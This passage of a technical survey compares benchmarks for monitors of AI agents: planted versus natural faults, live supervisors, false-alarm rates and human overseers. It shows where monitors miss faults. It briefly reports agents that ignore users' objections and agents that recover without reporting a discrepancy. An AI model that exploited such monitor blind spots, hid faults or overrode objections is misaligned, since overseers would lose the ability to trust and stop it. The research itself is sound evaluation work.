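This shows that the planted runs are roughly the right kind of text, but similar embeddings do not make faults equally hard to find. Changing 40 to 400 in one reply hardly affects the embedding of a nine-step run. Removing the card payment at step 5 would not affect it much either, but then no monitor could tell from the log that the price was wrong. Conversely, a failed flight booking and a failed refund may have very different embeddings because they use different words, even if a monitor would find the two mistakes equally easily.

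Xu and Gao compared planted and natural mistakes by testing which features reveal them. They took 468 failed runs of general agent tasks from AFTraj-2K and trained two simple classifiers to pick the faulty turn. The word classifier used the text of each turn by itself. The structure classifier used only the speaker's role, two markers that introduce a thought or an action, the turn's position and length, and the length of the run. Xu and Gao trained and tested the classifiers separately on planted and natural failures.

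| Method | Planted faults found (148 runs) | Natural faults found (320 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the turn | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Structure of the turn | 44.6% | 63.1% |
| Always the same turn number | 40.5% | 34.4% |

For planted faults, reading the words was about 20 points better than knowing the structure, but for natural faults it was no better. The wording of the planted mistakes therefore contained clues that were missing from the natural ones, even though both came from the same field of tasks.

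The natural failures also had regularities, since structure alone was enough to find 63% of them. Language models proposed and voted on the labels for these failures, so some of the pattern may come from how the models chose a step rather than from how agents fail.

*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader set of measures for comparing synthetic agent runs with real ones. The measures were designed for runs without planted faults, but most would also suit a benchmark of failures. Several use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares and ranges from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no overlap). For example, if an agent's tool calls to the order database, the policy and the payment system make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the total in real runs, and 60%, 20% and 20% in planted runs, the distance is 0.1.

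| Measure in *SynAE* | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Tool Usage Match | How often the runs use each tool |
| k-Step Planning | Which tool follows a given series of earlier tools |
| KNN-Precision | The share of synthetic texts with a similar real text |
| KNN-Recall | The share of real texts with a similar synthetic text |
| Task Difficulty Difference | The average gap between an agent's success rates on real and synthetic tasks |
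| Ranking Divergence | The rank correlation between the agents' orders on the two sets |

A benchmark that planted only wrong prices could have high precision and low recall. Each planted case would resemble some real case, but none would resemble a misread deadline or a refund the agent failed to issue.

The last two measures come closest to what a monitor's users need, if monitors take the place of the agents. Suppose three monitors find 80%, 60% and 40% of planted faults but 50%, 30% and 10% of natural ones. The average gap is 30 points, yet the order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. Another three monitors might find 60%, 50% and 40% of planted faults and 40%, 50% and 60% of natural ones. Their average gap is only 13 points, but the order is reversed and the correlation is −1. (Despite its name, a higher Ranking Divergence is better.)

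*SynAE* used three existing agent benchmarks as the real data and deliberately degraded copies of them, for example by masking words and having a language model fill the gaps. No single measure detected every kind of damage. One measure, the validity check, would need changing for planted faults because it tests whether the tool calls and final answer accomplish the task, and in a run with a successfully planted failure they should not.

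### How far the mix of faults matters

An average score over all planted faults can hide large differences between kinds of fault. For *VERSE*, Wang and colleagues had a language model read 1,354 failed runs, each with one planted fault, and name the faulty step. The table gives the model's accuracy for the six most common faults.

| Planted fault | Runs | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
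| Corrupted tool arguments | 135 | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Subtly wrong fix | 252 | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Badly formatted tool call | 162 | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| Deleted decisive edit | 90 | 4.4% | 87.8% |
| Premature finish | 169 | 0% | 100% |
| Duplicated retry | 244 | 0% | 3.7% |
| All fifteen kinds | 1,354 | 36.9% | 57.3% |

Leaving out the duplicated retries would have raised the exact score from 36.9% to about 45%, and the score within one step from 57.3% to about 69%, with the same model and runs. The model scored 0% on premature finishes mostly because of how the messages were numbered. That fault removes content, and the model picked the message right after the gap in all 169 runs.

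Wang and colleagues also tested the model on 208 failed runs from CodeTraceBench, a collection in which people had marked the steps that led to the failure. The model named a marked step in 22.6% of these runs and came within three steps of one in 39.9%. This looks much worse than the result for planted faults, but the tests differ in several ways. The human-labelled runs came from four agent systems and could have several marked steps each, while the runs with planted faults came from one system and had a single labelled step each.

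The human-labelled test should be easier because it accepts any of several steps as correct. Choosing a step at random would have found a marked one 9.7% of the time, so the model did a little over twice as well as chance. The solved runs in which Wang and colleagues planted faults had a median of about 127 messages, so a random guess would have found the planted step in roughly 1% of them. The model was far better on the planted faults, compared with chance, but this doesn't show that planting made the faults easier to find, because the two tests also used different agents and labelling rules.

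The diagnoses can still be useful despite their low agreement with human labels. In a separate experiment on 298 natural failures, correcting the step the model named turned 50.3% into successes. Wang and colleagues required each repair to succeed in two replays, which reduces the role of luck but doesn't show how often the agent would have recovered without the correction.

Planted and real faults can also be of entirely different kinds. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tested agents that look for the cause of a wrong figure in a company's data. For example, a dashboard might report revenue of 124 million dollars instead of 127 million because a table several steps earlier still holds yesterday's exchange rates. Unlike a monitor that reads a saved log, the agent opens tables, queries and incident reports itself, then names the object at fault.

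The experimenters planted faults by changing one object in a working system and running it again. They also collected real incidents, in which users had written queries that did not do what they wanted. No fault family appeared in both sets, so the total variation distance between their distributions of fault families was 1.0. Nearly all the real incidents involved faulty logic and produced a wrong result without an error message. The planted set included renamed columns, duplicated records and other structural faults, many of which raised an error.

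That difference affects one of the benchmark's main results. Kwok and colleagues call a correct answer unsupported if the agent opened fewer than half of the objects that link the cause to the symptom. In their largest comparison, seven models gave 431 correct answers on planted faults, and 75 of these (17%) were unsupported. All 75 were among the 326 correct answers on faults with an error message, and none were among the 105 on silent faults.

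Nearly all the real incidents were silent, so reweighting these results to match them would predict almost no unsupported answers. But Kwok and colleagues found unsupported correct answers on real incidents in an experiment with three other models. Adjusting for the mix of silent and visible faults was therefore not enough to predict how models would behave on real ones, though the change of models may explain part of the difference.

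### Whether the ranking carries over

AFTraj-2K allows a direct comparison because its test set has 108 planted and 55 natural failures. Each method reads a run turn by turn, and the turn it names in its first alarm counts as its answer. Xu and Gao tested four language models without special training and two trained classifiers. One, a word classifier, reads only the current turn. The other, called Probe, reads the internal state of Qwen3-8B after each turn, which reflects the whole run so far. Both classifiers learned from other AFTraj-2K runs, in which about two-thirds of the failures were planted.

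| Method | Planted | Natural | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (trained) | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Word classifier (trained) | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.0% | 58.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.9% | 50.9% | 35.0% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of the 163 faults, but only 36 of those were the same. The classifier found 19 more planted faults than GPT-4.1 and 19 fewer natural ones, so the tie depends on how many of each the test set contains.

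Probe's first place also depends on the mix. If planted faults have weight w and natural ones 1 − w, the two leading methods score

Probe: 77.8w + 30.9(1 − w)

DeepSeek V4 Pro: 63.9w + 54.5(1 − w).

Probe leads DeepSeek by 13.9 points on planted failures, while DeepSeek leads by 23.6 points on natural ones. Their overall scores would be equal if about 63% of the failures were planted (23.6/37.5). The test set is 66.3% planted, and Probe leads overall by two failures. If planted and natural failures had equal weight, DeepSeek would lead by 4.9 points.

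Xu and Gao's 95% interval for the crossing point runs from 38% to 92%, so the test can't establish which method is better at the released mix. The differences are clearer at the two extremes, where the intervals are about 2 to 26 points for Probe's lead on planted faults and about 10 to 37 points for DeepSeek's lead on natural ones.

A team that cares only about natural failures would set w to 0. Qwen3-8B would then move from fifth place to first, although the four untrained models are within four failures of one another on the natural set. The clear reversal is between the trained classifiers and the untrained models. The classifiers hold two of the top three places on planted faults but the bottom two on natural ones.

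Probe may do better on planted faults partly because of the mix of tasks. All 37 programming failures in the test set are planted, as are 49 of the 58 in mathematics, while 46 of the 68 in general agent tasks are natural. Probe found 94.6% of the programming faults. If programming faults are easier for it to locate, whether planted or natural, it would do better on the planted set.

Looking only at the general agent tasks removes this confusion but leaves few runs. The gap between detection rates on planted and natural faults shrinks from 46.9 points to 8.5 for Probe and from 45.7 to 12.5 for the word classifier. With only 22 planted failures, either remaining gap could be due to chance. On these tasks, Probe and DeepSeek both found 45.5% of the planted faults, but DeepSeek found more of the natural ones, 54.3% to Probe's 37.0%. No mix of planted and natural faults from these runs would put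 Probe ahead, so the crossing at 63% comes from the programming and mathematics runs. Under either explanation, which method ranks first depends on the makeup of the test set.

In *DataTrace*, by contrast, the models ranked in the same order on planted faults as on real incidents, although the two sets had no fault families in common. Kwok and colleagues made the comparison twice, with three models each time. The first comparison used 258 attempts on planted faults and 60 on ten real incidents. The second used, for each model, 128 attempts on planted faults and 39 or 40 on real ones.

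| Model | Correct on planted faults | Correct on real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% |

Two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. These models also differ so much in general ability that almost any sensible test might rank them this way. Kwok and colleagues call the first comparison underpowered.

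Although the models ranked in the same order on planted and real faults, the planted scores would have been a poor guide to which models were usable. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the cheaper model, found 41% of the planted causes but only two of 40 real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol led it by 27 percentage points on planted causes and by 92 on real ones.

The results from Aegis suggest that a ranking of models on planted failures is more likely to hold on real ones if the models were not trained on planted failures. Kong and colleagues gave the same models planted failures from Aegis-Bench and human-labelled failures from Who&When, and scored how well they named the faulty agents. Among the eight large models that they did not train, the rank correlation was 0.83. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on both, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from third to sixth. The order changed much more for models trained on planted failures.

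### Training on planted faults

The table shows micro-F1 scores for naming the faulty agents, before and after training on Aegis. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the answer key. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward for each answer, with partial credit for naming the right agent or the right type of error.

| Model | Training on Aegis | Planted (Aegis-Bench) | Human-labelled (Who&When) |
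|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 35.8% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Supervised | 76.5% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reinforcement | 49.7% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised | 64.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement | 45.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 42.0% | 55.6% |

Supervised training raised Qwen2.5-14B's score by 41 points on planted failures and by about one point on Who&When. The trained model led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 34 points on planted failures but trailed it by 4 on Who&When. Qwen3-8B gained 18 points on Who&When, so some of what it learned carried over. For both models, reinforcement learning produced a smaller gain than supervised training on planted failures and a larger one on Who&When.

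When supervised training continued past two passes through the data, scores on planted failures kept rising while scores on Who&When fell. Kong and colleagues suggest the models had begun to learn the style of the synthetic data. They stopped training at two passes because of this result, so Who&When is no longer a completely independent test of the supervised models.

The same problem appeared earlier in tools that look for bugs in code. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) describe detectors that scored above 90% on synthetic bugs, but fewer than one in ten of the detectors' warnings on real code was correct. They attribute this to a mismatch between the synthetic and real distributions, which they reduced by training first on synthetic bugs and then on real ones.

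A difference in how common bugs are can cause a drop of this size by itself. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 10% of correct code. If half of the test cases contain a bug, 90% of its warnings are right. If one case in a hundred contains a bug, only about 8% of its warnings are right, even when each synthetic bug is a perfect copy of a real one.

Training on planted bugs has also helped with natural ones. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained language models to criticise code, using bugs that contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's answers. On code with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. However, a person had already noticed the natural bugs in that test, and bugs that everyone had missed might be harder for the models too.

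One remedy is to plant the mistakes that models make by themselves. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested this on multiplication of four-digit numbers and on small Sudoku puzzles. They studied the errors of trained models and wrote a program that plants similar ones. In one example, the program changes the sum of 9,872 and 86,380 from 96,252 to 106,252, as if the model had carried a digit wrongly.

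They then trained three small models on worked solutions, a fifth of which contained one to four planted errors. Each error was followed by an announcement of the mistake and a correct version of the step. The models learned to write the announcement and the correction, but not the error.

To check whether the program's errors matched real ones, Wu and colleagues trained each model on correct solutions only, then collected 100 of its multiplication errors. For each error, they had the program generate 10,000 errors for the same step. The model's exact error was among them in 95% to 99% of cases. For 70% of the errors from one model, Qwen2.5, more than 15% of the program's errors were identical to the model's.

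Even so, the models trained on planted errors recognised them much more often than errors that a model had made without interference.

| Model and task | Recognised planted errors | Recognised a model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

In these tests, the model's own errors came from the version that had trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognised most of these errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the planted ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed, it repeated the original error. The Sudoku result is weaker evidence about matched errors, because Wu and colleagues measured the match only for multiplication.

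Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context, because a model makes its own errors in particular situations. The program planted errors at random steps, so many landed where the model would normally calculate correctly and could easily notice a wrong result. When the model makes its own error, repeating the calculation may produce the same wrong number. The check with 10,000 samples shows that the program could have produced the model's error at that step, but not that it planted errors at the steps where the model tends to fail.

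These were small models checking their own arithmetic, and a separate monitor may not share an agent's weaknesses. But if the shop's monitor and refund agent use the same language model, both may misread the same sentence in the refund policy. Planting wrong prices at random steps would not reveal this shared mistake, no matter how closely each price resembled a real one.

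## From finding a fault in a log to catching it in time

A monitor that reads the finished refund log can compare the price at step 3 with the card payment at step 5 and the confirmation at step 8. To stop the overpayment, it would have to raise the alarm before an irreversible step, when it has only a prefix of the run, meaning the steps so far. It would not yet know whether the run will fail, because the agent might still notice the wrong price, and each false alarm would delay a refund that a customer is owed. *PrefixGuard* (2026) compares the finished log to an aircraft's black box and the live monitor to a cockpit alarm.

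A monitor may have little time to raise a well-founded alarm. In the refund run, it has from step 5, when the agent opens the card payment, to step 7, when the money may leave the shop. Before step 5, a monitor could object only that nobody has checked the price, which is also true of many correct refunds.

### CatchBench's three states of information

*CatchBench* tests monitors before, during and after a run, using only the information available at each stage. Before the run, a monitor has only the agent's configuration and must identify which tools the task doesn't need. During the run, it receives a growing prefix of the record and must predict failure or detect a fault as it enters. Afterwards, it has the complete record and must determine whether the run failed, which step was at fault and what kind of fault it was. These tests use different data and metrics, so their scores can't be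 compared.

One test isolates the effect of seeing more of a run. It applies the same methods to the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each run's steps, and to the full run. The runs contain no planted faults. They are 376 attempts to fix software, half of which failed, and 660 τ-bench runs, 363 of which failed. The methods calculate a risk score from features such as the number of steps and the links between them, and none of them is a language model.

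The metric is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Runs | Method | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Size and event counts | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.673 | 0.663 |
| Software | All features | 0.813 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.819 |
| Software | One untrained measure of the run's own links | 0.364 | 0.534 | 0.589 | 0.648 |
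| τ-bench | Size and event counts | 0.632 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.619 |
| τ-bench | All features | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.644 | 0.665 |
| τ-bench | One untrained measure of the run's own links | 0.503 | 0.530 | 0.565 | 0.568 |

On the software runs, the method with all features did almost as well after a quarter of the run as at the end. Much of this early success may come from run length, because failed software runs tend to be shorter. When the researchers modeled the effect of size as a curve instead of a straight line, size alone scored 0.794 at the 25% cut, and adding the links between steps raised the score by only 0.005.

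A live monitor could not use that clue in the same way. If a 25% prefix has ten steps, the complete run has about 40, but a monitor watching the tenth step doesn't know that it has seen a quarter of the run. *CatchBench* warns that a good result at 25% is not the same as raising an alarm at a particular time. Cutting every run after the same number of steps would remove the clue.

*CatchBench* also reports a time to detection, the earliest cut at which a method's ROC-AUC reaches 0.70. The method with all features reached 0.70 at the 25% cut on the software runs, and no method reached it at any cut on τ-bench. Because ROC-AUC measures how well a method ranks a whole collection of runs, this time doesn't show when an alarm would have sounded in any one run.

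Language models also tend to be somewhat less accurate when they read a run piece by piece. *CatchBench* asked ten models to find the decisive step in 126 short failed runs from Who&When, using either the whole log or successively longer prefixes. Seven did better with the whole log, by 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-5.5, the most accurate, scored 45.2% with the whole log and 39.7% with prefixes, a difference that could be due to chance. The three weakest models did slightly better with prefixes. Every run had failed, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

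### Scoring the first alarm

A live monitor produces a score pₜ at every step, and the user chooses a threshold θ. The first alarm comes at

t̂ = min{t : pₜ ≥ θ}.

Alarms after the first matter less, because by then someone has already interrupted the agent or decided not to. *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark of errors in household tasks, subtracts the step where the error began from the alarm's step, t̂, and classifies the alarm as early, on target, late or missed. It measures false alarms separately, on runs without errors. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) stops the run at the alarm and counts a failure as detected only if the alarm came at or after the labelled step, since an earlier alarm can't have been a response to the mistake.

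Applied to the refund run with step 3 as the label, the two rules disagree about the most reasonable alarm.

| First alarm | *HelpMeOut* | *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* | Can the shop still stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Early | Not detected | Yes |
| Step 3 | On target | Detected | Yes |
| Step 5 | Late | Detected | Yes |
| Step 8 | Late | Detected | No |

At step 5 the evidence has just reached the monitor and the money is still in the account. *HelpMeOut* would still put an alarm at step 5 in the same class as one at step 8, and the other rule would give both full credit. A shop would need a benchmark that also records when the evidence appeared and when the payment became irreversible.

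Even a high share of early alarms can be mostly due to chance. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which studies failures within a language model's text, compares monitors with alarms placed at random. In the refund run, an alarm placed at random among the nine steps would come before the payment at step 7 two times in three, so a monitor that warned in time in 70% of such runs would be barely better than chance.

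Zhang and colleagues score monitors on AFTraj-2K with Exact-Step F1, which combines two shares. The first is the share of all failed runs in which the monitor named the exact step. The second is the same share, calculated only over failed runs in which the monitor raised an alarm. Neither includes successful runs, so a monitor could interrupt every successful run without lowering its score. Exact-Step F1 therefore has to be read together with a false-alarm rate.

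False alarms also accumulate over a run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a safe sequence as a false alarm if the monitor's score crosses the threshold at any step. If a monitor makes 17 independent checks and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 16%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% per check.

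A good ROC-AUC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold either. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), *PrefixGuard* already showed that a monitor can rank runs well and still give poor first alerts when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose 10% of successful runs get higher risk scores than every failed run, and the other 90% get lower ones. The ROC-AUC is 0.9, but any threshold that catches even one failure also flags at least 10% of the successful runs.

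A monitor that is too optimistic can also raise alarms too late. *BAGEN* (2026) had models predict during a run whether an agent could still solve a box-pushing puzzle within its budget. In runs that eventually failed, more than 70% of the predictions were still "yes" after the agent had spent 60% of the budget. The predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth.

### ReplayRCA's live supervisors

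ReplayRCA measures the effect of an alarm. In its live track, Canale and Soulis show a supervisor model a recorded run up to each irreversible action: a refund, a cancellation, an email, a stock adjustment or the final declaration that the task is complete. The supervisor is shown the pending action and either lets it proceed or replaces it with another. It may intervene only once per run and is not shown how the recorded run ended.

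The supervisor's effect is its causal repair, measured the same way as for diagnoses of finished runs. The net score for a run is the causal repair minus a 5-point penalty for intervening, or 0 if the supervisor never intervened. All supervisors judge the same 87 recorded runs, of which 62 failed and 25 succeeded. A run has 17 checkpoints on average.

| Supervisor | Net score | Effect on failed runs | Interventions in 62 failed runs | False alarms in 25 successful runs |
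|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 59 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 62 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 61 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 62 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 62 | 3 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failed run but raised the agent's success rate by less than 50 points. Much of the difficulty was therefore in choosing when and how to intervene, rather than in suspecting that something was wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did well as a supervisor even though it had also been the agent in 41 of the 62 failures, so sharing a model with the agent did not prevent it from correcting many of the agent's mistakes.

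The difference between the top two supervisors was not statistically significant, and only three of the ten pairwise differences remained significant after correction. These two also wrote the most at each checkpoint, about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens including reasoning, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Canale and Soulis did not vary output length in the live track, so its effect is unknown.

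Every failed run came from one of three weaker agents, while 18 of the 25 successful runs came from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. A supervisor that recognised Qwen's style could therefore have judged those runs successful without checking them. To address this, Canale and Soulis added six successful runs from the weaker agents and showed them to four of the supervisors. Across all supervisors, false alarms were less common on the weaker agents' successful runs (5 of 59 judgements) than on Qwen's (16 of 90). Supervisors relying on Qwen's style would have produced the opposite pattern.

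#### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Four of the supervisors had also diagnosed the same 62 failures after the runs had ended, using the complete logs and the information that each run had failed.

| Model | Repair after the fact | Repair live | Difference (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) | 0.002 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to +6) | 0.45 |
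| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to +7) | 0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 (−8 to +14) | 0.61 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol had a detectable gap, and it remained significant after correction for the four comparisons. The 62 failures are too few to rule out a moderate gap for the other three models. GPT-6 Luna's interval, for example, includes a loss of 14 points.

The two tracks also allow different corrections. A model diagnosing a run afterward may replace any step, while a live supervisor may replace only an irreversible action. This restriction probably doesn't explain most of GPT-6.1 Sol's gap, because 90% of its valid post-hoc answers named a step where a live supervisor could have acted. Those answers had an average repair of +48.2 points. A cleaner test would limit post-hoc diagnoses to the same steps, which Canale and Soulis leave for future work.

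Another possible explanation is that GPT-6.1 Sol often used its one live intervention to make the agent check something rather than to correct the mistake. In the failed runs, 81% of its interventions made the agent read a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to act earliest. In the refund run, this would mean making the agent open the card payment rather than enter the right amount. The agent might still refund 400 euros, and the supervisor could not intervene again. When reviewing a finished run, the model could place its one correction at the mistake itself.

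### When faults are rare

In ReplayRCA, 71% of the live runs were heading for failure. A shop's refund agent would presumably fail much less often, and, as with the detectors of code bugs, a larger share of the alarms would then be false. If π is the share of runs with a fault, d the share of faulty runs that the monitor flags and f the share of clean runs that it flags, its precision is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

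A monitor that catches 80% of faults and raises false alarms on 5% of fault-free runs has a precision of 94% when half of the runs are faulty, but 14% when 1% are. In 10,000 refunds with 100 faults, it would raise 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

The monitor can still be useful despite its low precision. If each fault would cost the shop 360 euros, stopping 80 of them saves 28,800 euros, or about 50 euros for each of the 575 alarms. That is worthwhile if a person can check a refund in a few minutes and reliably recognises the 80 real faults, but not if every alarm cancels the refund and loses a customer.

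For half of its alarms to be correct at a fault rate of 1%, the same monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% per run. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n independent clean runs, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is roughly 3/n, so the shop would need about 370 clean runs without a false alarm to support a claim of 0.8%. ReplayRCA has 25 successful runs, which is too few. Claude Haiku 5.5 raised one false alarm in those 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 20%.

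The fault rate also affects whether a supervisor is worth using. Suppose one intervenes in every failed run, with an average repair of e points, and its false alarms do no harm beyond the 5-point charge. It gains more than it costs if

π(e − 5) > 5(1 − π)f.

At the measured rates, GPT-6.1 Sol would break even when about 2% of runs fail, and GPT-6 Luna when about 5% do. These thresholds are based on three false alarms for Sol and eight for Luna, and on the 5-point penalty that Canale and Soulis chose. When they changed the penalty to 0, 10 or 20 points, the order of the five supervisors stayed the same, but they did not vary the mix of runs.

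A benchmark that pairs each faulty run with one clean twin has a fault rate of 50% by design. Its results are still useful where faults are rare if it reports d and f separately, because each team can then put its own fault rate into the formula.

### Recovering without reporting the fault

The refund agent might see the card payment at step 5, refund 40 euros and never mention the discrepancy. The customer gets the right amount, but the shop doesn't learn that its database returns wrong prices, and another agent may overpay the next customer.

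*Sabot*, a small project by the independent developer Jott2121, recorded recovery and detection separately. The project planted 900 faults in live runs of three frameworks for building agent systems, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, then checked whether the systems' own reviewer agents and guardrails flagged them. The median detection rate was 16.7%. In every configuration, the most common outcome was a correct final answer without any flag, which occurred for 51% to 61% of valid faults.

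In a second round, the reviewers had to report every inconsistency before giving their verdict, and the median rose to 55.0%. Reviewers did not always act on the faults they reported. In one run, where the fault changed a measurement from 47.1 to 74.1, the reviewer quoted the conflicting values and then approved the work. Some reports were unrelated to any planted fault. When the project secretly substituted a weaker model, reviewers' reports counted as detections in 24.5% of runs, but so did 26.0% of reports in clean runs.

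These figures come from the project's own page and are based on one model and five repetitions of each case. They illustrate how recovery differs from detection but are weak evidence of how often other agents recover.

Agents recovered much less often in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026). The experiment replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London. In 277 cases, the agent had solved the task in the clean run and the altered run's tool calls executed without errors. The altered run ended wrong in 186 of these cases (67%).

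The scoring method can hide this damage. Over all 1,085 pairs of clean and altered runs, a program that checked the tool calls and values measured a rise of 22 percentage points in the error rate. A panel of three language models that compared each answer with a description of the task measured a rise of only 2.5 points. A reader who saw only the panel's result could conclude that the agents had recovered from nearly all the faults.

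Gurram also tested a rule-based monitor that can withhold the agent's answer. One rule stops the run at the second tool or validation error, and another withholds answers containing a number that appears in no tool reply. The error rule fired in 3.2% of 374 runs with a wrong but valid argument, compared with 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without the fault. The altered call runs normally, so it produces no error for the rule to count.

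With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this monitor reduced wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% of 600 tasks while withholding a third of the answers. Withholding the same number at random would have reduced wrong answers to 37.1%, so the share of wrong answers alone makes the monitor look more effective than it was. These figures depend on a crude text match to determine which answers were right.

With the more careful program, the monitor did worse than chance. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, and the agent had answered 100 of those wrongly in a separate run without the monitor. Choosing 186 tasks at random would have caught 130 wrong answers on average. Some of this difference may come from variation between the two runs. The experiment also used older agents and simple rules, so it doesn't show that language-model monitors fail in the same way. The result is still a good reason to compare any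 monitor that can withhold answers with random withholding.

### People as the overseers

SAGE's radar operators faced simulated aircraft during their normal work. The closest recent equivalent for AI agents is *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. The researchers controlled whether the agent's output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

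Showing people more of the run doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who checked a computer-use agent from a detailed list of its steps missed small errors with large consequences. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The interface would have looked like a success on a benchmark that measured only time or confidence.

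People also miss natural errors during live work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments run by a person and a team of AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents it calls cogs. Agents often found problems through code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The agents may therefore have caught some of the errors that the person missed. The errors that only a person would catch may also matter most.

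Noticing an error in time is useful only if the agent can still be stopped. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes incidents in which agents completed consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react. With less autonomous agents, intervention most often failed because the agent continued or went further after the user objected (25 of 42 cases). ReplayRCA avoids both problems by holding each irreversible action until the supervisor answers. The method in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) instead returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint after an alarm, before the agent delivers an answer. That would work for the refund agent at step 6, but after step 7 the shop would have to ask the customer to return 360 euros.
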